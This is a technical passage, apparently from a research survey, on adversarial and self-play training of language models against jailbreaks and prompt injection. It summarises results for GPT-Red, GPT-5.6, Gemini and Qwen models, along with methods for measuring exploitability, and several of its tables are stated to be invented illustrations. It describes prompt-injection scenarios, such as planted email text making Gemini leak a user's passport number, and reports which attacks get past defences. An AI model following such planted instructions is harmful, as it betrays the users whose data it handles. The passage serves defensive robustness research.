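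Wen and colleagues report that their defenders resisted attacks better than the baselines without becoming less helpful, and that their attackers learned new combinations of tactics. Requiring the defender to reason in a fixed format reduced its general ability, so they required this only of the attacker.

### One attacker against many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, is by far the largest of these runs. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. It focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page, email or file is meant to make a model follow an outsider's instructions instead of the user's.

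Each iteration picks a task, a point where the attacker may insert text, and one defender from the population. The attacker tests its drafts and submits one, and then training updates both models. The two models' rewards are often not exact opposites, because the defender must also finish its original task, and an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise gets no reward.

Wallace and colleagues studied the dynamics in smaller controlled experiments between an attacker without safety training and a smaller GPT-5-series defender. The attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist that strategy, after which the attacker moved on to another. Simple strategies appeared early in training and more complex ones only late.

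The defender's robustness on separate test attacks rose almost steadily. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that faced a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could test its drafts. The attacker's success rate in training kept swinging while the defender improved, so it was a poor measure of progress.

Wallace and colleagues also saved copies of both models during training and played them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking defenders from any point in training. Attackers trained against a fixed defender were strong mainly against that defender and more likely to settle on a few strategies.

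An attacker trained against a single defender, even one that was learning, also often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths forced it to learn each one's weaknesses. In one test, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and many of the attacks it found for one failed against the others. If one defender is weak to role-play and another to translation, an attacker that faces both can't rely on role-play alone and has to learn which attack works on each.

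Choosing defenders at random from a population approximates the mixture of strategies in the classical proofs better than a moving average does. Those proofs also require low regret, which nothing guarantees here.

### How GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red

OpenAI added attacks written by GPT-Red to GPT-5.6's ordinary reinforcement learning, alongside its other tasks. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way for each model since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 did not take part in the game that produced GPT-Red.

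Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every held-out test, and up to 89%. When GPT-Red attacked the model directly in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of one especially hard class of attacks inserted into chat messages, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

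The sub-4% figure is closer to a measure of exploitability than the others, because GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would probably find more attacks that work. Wallace and colleagues expect this, since they plan to use each more robust model to train a stronger attacker. They also say that robustness remains far from solved.

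### Convergence or steady improvement

Testing saved attackers against saved defenders can distinguish three possibilities that look alike in a reward curve. The invented figures below show how often attackers saved at different points in a training run might break the defender saved at step 200.

| Kind of run | Attacker from step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% |
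| Cycling | 10% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| Settled by step 200 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Wallace and colleagues' results for their saved models match the first row. Attackers that cycled through a few strategies would lose to some defenders they had beaten before, but this rarely happened. The pair hadn't settled either. At an equilibrium, the attacker is already a best reply to the defender, so a later attacker could not do better against the same defender. GPT-Red also still had some success against every model it trained against, whereas it would have none at the equilibrium in Liu's theorem.

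These results come from one kind of task, so they don't rule out cycles on other kinds. They also give more evidence about attackers than about defenders. A defender can learn to resist new attacks while forgetting how to resist old ones, which *DACE* defines as adversarial forgetting. The steady rise in robustness on separate tests suggests that forgetting was limited, but a full check would also test later defenders against earlier attackers.

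The other projects offer less evidence. Liu and colleagues plot each role's success during training, but each curve depends on both players at once. Paulus and colleagues' attacker had an 11.3% success rate against their finished Qwen defender, compared with 55.6% against the original model, with ten attempts per request in both cases. The defender had improved greatly, but its own training partner still succeeded against it sometimes, so that run converged only partially by the definition in the first section.

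At OpenAI's scale, "convergence" may not have a clear meaning. Each generation starts from a more capable model and adds new tasks and kinds of attack to the training set. The weights θ, the attacks δ and the loss all change between generations, so the players have no fixed game to solve. Within a single run the game is closer to fixed, and the evidence suggests improvement that had not yet leveled off. The evidence doesn't show where it would level off, or whether longer training would bring back the cycles that the theory allows.

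Smaller projects could run the same test on models they have already trained. Playing ten saved attackers against ten saved defenders on 100 requests takes 10,000 conversations, less than half the number of seeds in Self-RedTeam's training set. The results would show whether the last attackers were still gaining on the last defender when training stopped. But the test can only reveal weaknesses that the run's own attackers found, so a separate attack on the finished defender could still do better.

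## Attacking the finished model

A defender adapts to the attacker it trains with, which makes that attacker a poor test of the defender's robustness. Paulus and colleagues report that their defender resists its own attacker fairly well, as expected. The exploitability test from the first section is more informative because it optimizes a new adversary against the frozen defender, here with a stated budget. Because the defender no longer changes, the new adversary can improve without the cycling that affects training when both players learn. Projects that train attacker and defender in turn already have most of the code for this. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, for example, includes a mode that trains only the attacker.

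### From 2% to 30%

Suppose the attacker succeeds on 2% of requests at the end of training. The developer freezes the defender, collects 500 harmful requests that neither model has seen, and has the old attacker write one prompt for each. It succeeds on 10, which matches the 2% from training. A new attacker, trained against the frozen defender and allowed ten prompts per request, succeeds on 150, or 30%. Exploitability, measured in attack success instead of loss, is therefore at least 28 percentage points, plus or minus about four for sampling error, so the run converged only partially even if its training curves were flat.

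Some of that gap may come from the extra tries. If each of the old attacker's prompts had an independent 2% chance of success, ten tries would succeed on 18% of requests, and better attacks would account for only the other 12 points. But if the old attacker always succeeded on the same 10 requests and never on the others, ten tries would still give 2%. The developer can measure how much the extra tries matter by giving the old attacker ten tries too.

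The 30% is a lower bound on the best permitted attacker's success rate, since that attacker does at least as well as the one the developer found. An attacker with a hundred tries might reach 60%. A high rate therefore shows a weakness, but if the new attacker had also reached only 2%, the result could have come from either a robust defender or a poor search. The new attacker must also use only the kinds of attack that training allowed, or the gap will include the effect of a wrong perturbation set.

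Errors by the judge can invalidate the lower bound. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attacker with ten tries appears to succeed on 9.6% of requests against a perfect defender, and an attacker with a hundred tries on 63%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found that reported success can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes a judge that replaces one open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks and accepts missing some jailbreaks to avoid false alarms, which suits a lower bound. But the paper warns that an attacker may also be able to manipulate this judge by optimizing against it. A developer can reduce that risk by training the attacker with one judge and scoring it with another.

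### How much a learned attacker misses

In small games, a computer can calculate the best possible attacker, so researchers can measure how far a learned attacker falls short. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against fixed players and compared their winnings with the exact maximum. In Leduc poker, a game with a tiny deck, an opponent that stored its estimates in a table achieved 99.6% of the possible gain against a random player, while one that used a neural network achieved 86%.

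They also tested both attacks against simple strategies in a much larger version of poker. Against a player that always calls, the learned opponent found 69% of the possible gain, while a hand-built search method found 99%. Against a random player, the learned opponent found 99% and the hand-built method 65%. A developer should therefore try several kinds of attack and keep the highest result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this for games with many players, using three best responses with different algorithms and starting points, and still reports the result as a lower bound.

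A generally strong attacker can miss weaknesses that an attacker targeting the model would find. In Leduc poker, a nearly optimal player won 0.72 per game against one of Timbers and colleagues' trained agents, while a perfect exploiter would have won about 2.4. A standard set of jailbreak prompts can similarly understate a language model's weakness.

Exploiters have also beaten agents from league training, in which agents train against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a competitive game in which new exploiters, trained until they stopped improving, beat league-trained agents about 94% of the time. Independently trained agents lost 91% to 96% of the time, and none of the agents was close to equilibrium.

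Repeating the attack on models saved during training shows whether further training makes it less successful. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this with an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. New opponents won about 1.0 units per round against a copy saved after 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against later copies. This comparison is better evidence of convergence than a reward curve, although the later copies may just have been harder for the opponents' small network to exploit.

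### Saved attackers against saved defenders

A test that takes less compute is to play saved attackers against saved defenders, as Wallace and colleagues did. They also built a fixed test from attacks collected in past self-play and frozen-attacker runs. The figures below are invented and continue the 2% example.

| Attacker | Defender, step 100 | Defender, step 300 | Defender, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
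| Saved at step 100 | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| Saved at step 300 | 45% | 25% | 8% |
| Saved at step 500 | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| New attacker for each defender, ten times the search | 60% | 45% | 30% |

A training log would record only the diagonal, where success falls from 30% to 25% to 2%. The last column shows that the final defender has partly lost its resistance to the oldest attacker, which succeeds on 20% of requests. This lower bound is ten times the 2% in the log, and finding it took no extra training. The bottom row falls by 15 points in each interval, so the defender was still improving when training stopped. If the row had been 60%, 31% and 30%, more training of the same kind would probably have helped little.

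### Success against compute

A single success rate does not show how much effort an attack took. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess player that loses to one clever line of play and a player that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a player can be, but exploiting the first takes far more effort.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots attack success against the total number of arithmetic operations the attacker uses, including those for running the target, searching for prompts, and running any attacker model and judge. It also reports the compute at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. The table shows its results for Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning for safety, averaged over ten random seeds, with compute in trillions of operations per request. The template attack wraps the request in ready-made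 text that disguises it.

| Attack | Success in 10 steps, before | Success in 10 steps, after | Compute for 50% success, before | Compute for 50% success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| Template | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |

Safety training somewhat increased the compute needed for the two attacks that use less than GCG, but it made the model easier to break with GCG. In another model family, ordinary instruction training made the model most robust, and two later training stages reduced that robustness. Ten steps is a short search for GCG, so "not reached" is only weak evidence that a longer search would fail. Larger models also take more compute to attack, partly because each run of the model takes more operations. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 times as many weights as a smaller one took 20 times as much compute to break with GCG.

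The ranking of models can also depend on how strong the attacker is. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a quickly built exploiter did worse against two of the newly trained agents than against an agent trained by imitation. With the best exploiters the researchers could find, the order was less clear. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) plots an exploiter's score against its training time. The same kind of plot would work equally well for a language model attacker.

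### Training rounds against attack cost

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) applied this design to training length. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights into classifiers, such as spam detectors, and trained them against GCG suffixes. In each round, they trained the model on 1,000 examples, as in He and colleagues' R2D2 runs, and saved a copy. After training, they attacked the saved copies.

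The training search grew from 8 steps in the first round to 64 in the last, because a search of fixed strength soon almost never succeeded. Keeping the search fixed would have made the problem look solved in the log. The final test used 128 steps, twice as many as the last round of training.

On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. A few thousand training examples can therefore greatly reduce attack success. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to reach the same robustness.

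More search still broke the trained models. The odds of success rose roughly as a power of the compute:

success/(1 − success) ∝ (compute)^a

If a = 1 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time, ten times the compute raises this to 17% and a hundred times to 67%. Exploitability keeps rising with compute on such a curve, so anyone claiming that a model has converged needs to state how much compute the attacker had.

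Howe and colleagues then asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope of attack compute against training compute was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the training compute would raise the compute the attacker needs by only 41%. Larger models started from a better position. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but they are extrapolating from classifiers of up to about 12 billion weights.

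Their results also depended on where in the prompt the attack appeared. Training on suffixes protected the larger models fairly well against attack text inserted 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted attack text at the start.

### Old attacks and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) has the clearest comparison of old and newly optimized attacks on a deployed model. In its scenario, an attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini send out private information, such as the user's passport number. For Gemini 2.5, the developers generated successful attacks on the model, paired them with safe responses and fine-tuned the model on the pairs.

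The first test reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The second test used new attacks optimized against Gemini 2.5. TAP and the actor-critic attack write natural language, while beam search adds random-looking tokens.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
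|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Across the six tests, the average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. The new model was much more robust, but far less so than one would expect from the 18%. The developers write that without the new attacks they would have overestimated its robustness. TAP's best calendar attack needed 2,160 queries on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0.

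The adversarial training data included email tools but not the calendar, which may explain why TAP did so much better on the calendar, although the two tasks could also differ in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in much more than its adversarial training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

A newly optimized attack can be weaker than an old one. The developers also tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, such as warnings in the prompt, with three attacks each. Attacks optimized against the defended model did at least as well as the old ones in 16 of 24 cases. They did worse in the other eight, where the defence may have given the search a poor signal without removing the weakness. It's therefore worth running the old attacks as well and keeping the higher success rate.

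Nasr and others tested published defences in a similar way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past many that had looked strong in their original evaluations.

### Whether a fix spreads to other prompts

Developers often fine-tune a model on the failures that testers report, and then test it again. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models this as a contest between an evaluator and a trainer. Each makes new prompts by transforming old ones, and fine-tuning on a prompt protects the model against every prompt within distance ε of it.

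The simplest example puts prompts on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator has five evenly spaced prompts and sends one per round. The trainer learns from each prompt and may add one copy per round, shifted by a third or two-thirds of the circle. A fix protects prompts within a distance ε. Prompts two places apart are two-fifths of the circle apart, so a copy shifted by a third lands 1/15 from one of the evaluator's prompts. If ε is less than 1/15, the copies protect none of the remaining prompts, and all five get through. If ε is 0.08, the fourth prompt fails. A small difference in ε can therefore determine whether the trainer blocks a prompt before the evaluator sends it or only fixes prompts that have already got through.

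To see how far fixes spread in practice, they fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 47 jailbreak prompts and tested them on 2,999 others. They sampled ten replies to each test prompt and measured the prompt's distance from the nearest training prompt in the original model's internal representation. In all three families, the fine-tuned models refused less often as this distance grew. General ability hardly changed, and the models refused at most one in thirty harmless requests.

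This is good evidence that a small repair stays local. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because the 47 prompts were fixed and the fine-tuning used a rank-1 correction, the smallest possible. Still, Howe and colleagues' failure to protect against attacks at the start of a prompt fits the same pattern. Sorting a new attacker's successes by distance from the training attacks would be useful in any run. Close successes suggest that the model hasn't finished learning from the training attacks, and distant ones suggest that the training attacks covered too little.

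### Refusals and repeated runs

A model that refuses every request defeats every attack, so each test should also count how many harmless requests the model refuses. Suppose new attacks succeed 30% of the time against one model, which refuses 2% of harmless requests, and 5% of the time against another, which refuses 40%. The second model resists attacks better, but that doesn't make it a better solution to the original problem. The harmless requests should include some that merely sound dangerous, and an attacker can also search for harmless requests that the model refuses.

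Results across random seeds should be summarized differently for attackers and defenders. If three new attackers succeed on 30%, 12% and 28% of requests against one frozen model, the estimate of its exploitability is 30%, because the other two attackers searched less well. The developer should choose the best attacker on one set of requests and score it on another, since the best of several noisy results is usually partly lucky. But if three defenders trained with different seeds give in to 30%, 12% and 28% of attacks, the average and the spread both matter, because they show what the training method usually produces.

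### Longer training, a stronger adversary or a different objective

A 30% success rate for the new attacker isn't enough to tell what went wrong in training. The defender may have needed more passes, the training adversary may have searched too little, or the objective may have rewarded the wrong thing, for example by steering the adversary towards a single harmful answer.

The old attacker's 2% suggests that the defender has learned to resist the attacks it saw, so repeating them would probably achieve little. Longer training could still help if the attacker keeps learning, because it would have more time to find new attacks. Howe and colleagues' curves can't show whether longer training would help, because their schedule increased the strength of the search from round to round.

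A factorial experiment would separate the explanations by trying every combination of the three changes. For latent adversarial training, the design could compare:

- the usual number of updates with four times as many
- 8 ascent steps with 32
- a single target answer with an objective that has no target

This gives eight recipes, or 24 models with three seeds each. Going from 8 to 32 steps triples the computation per update, judging by He and colleagues' estimate for eight steps. The four combinations of length and search take 1, 3, 4 and 12 times the computation of an ordinary run. With two objectives and three seeds, the total is equivalent to 120 ordinary runs, not counting attacks on the finished models.

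The developer should test every model against new attackers, with the same budget, requests and judge, and also test it on the harmless requests. Results for attacks inside and outside the permitted training set should be recorded separately. Longer runs need a learning-rate schedule that covers their full length, so a copy saved early in a long run can't replace the final model from a short one.

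These invented results for the new attacker's success show why the changes need to be combined:

| Adversary's objective | Usual length, 8 steps | Four times as long, 8 steps | Usual length, 32 steps | Four times as long, 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single target | 30% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| No target | 29% | 27% | 23% | 9% |

Combining longer training with a stronger search lowers the attack success rate to 10%. Adding up their separate effects, 2 points for longer training and 6 for the stronger search, would give 22%. The combination does better because the extra passes help mainly when the adversary supplies better attacks. The new objective makes almost no difference.

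The design also uses the runs efficiently. If separately trained models differ with a standard deviation of 6 points, comparing three models with three others gives a standard error of 4.9 points. The full design estimates the average effect of each change by comparing 12 models with 12 others, which lowers the standard error to about 2.4 points. That would be small enough to detect the benefit of stronger search, but not a 1-point effect.

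If all eight recipes stayed near 30%, the next things to change would be the set of permitted attacks and the number of trainable weights.
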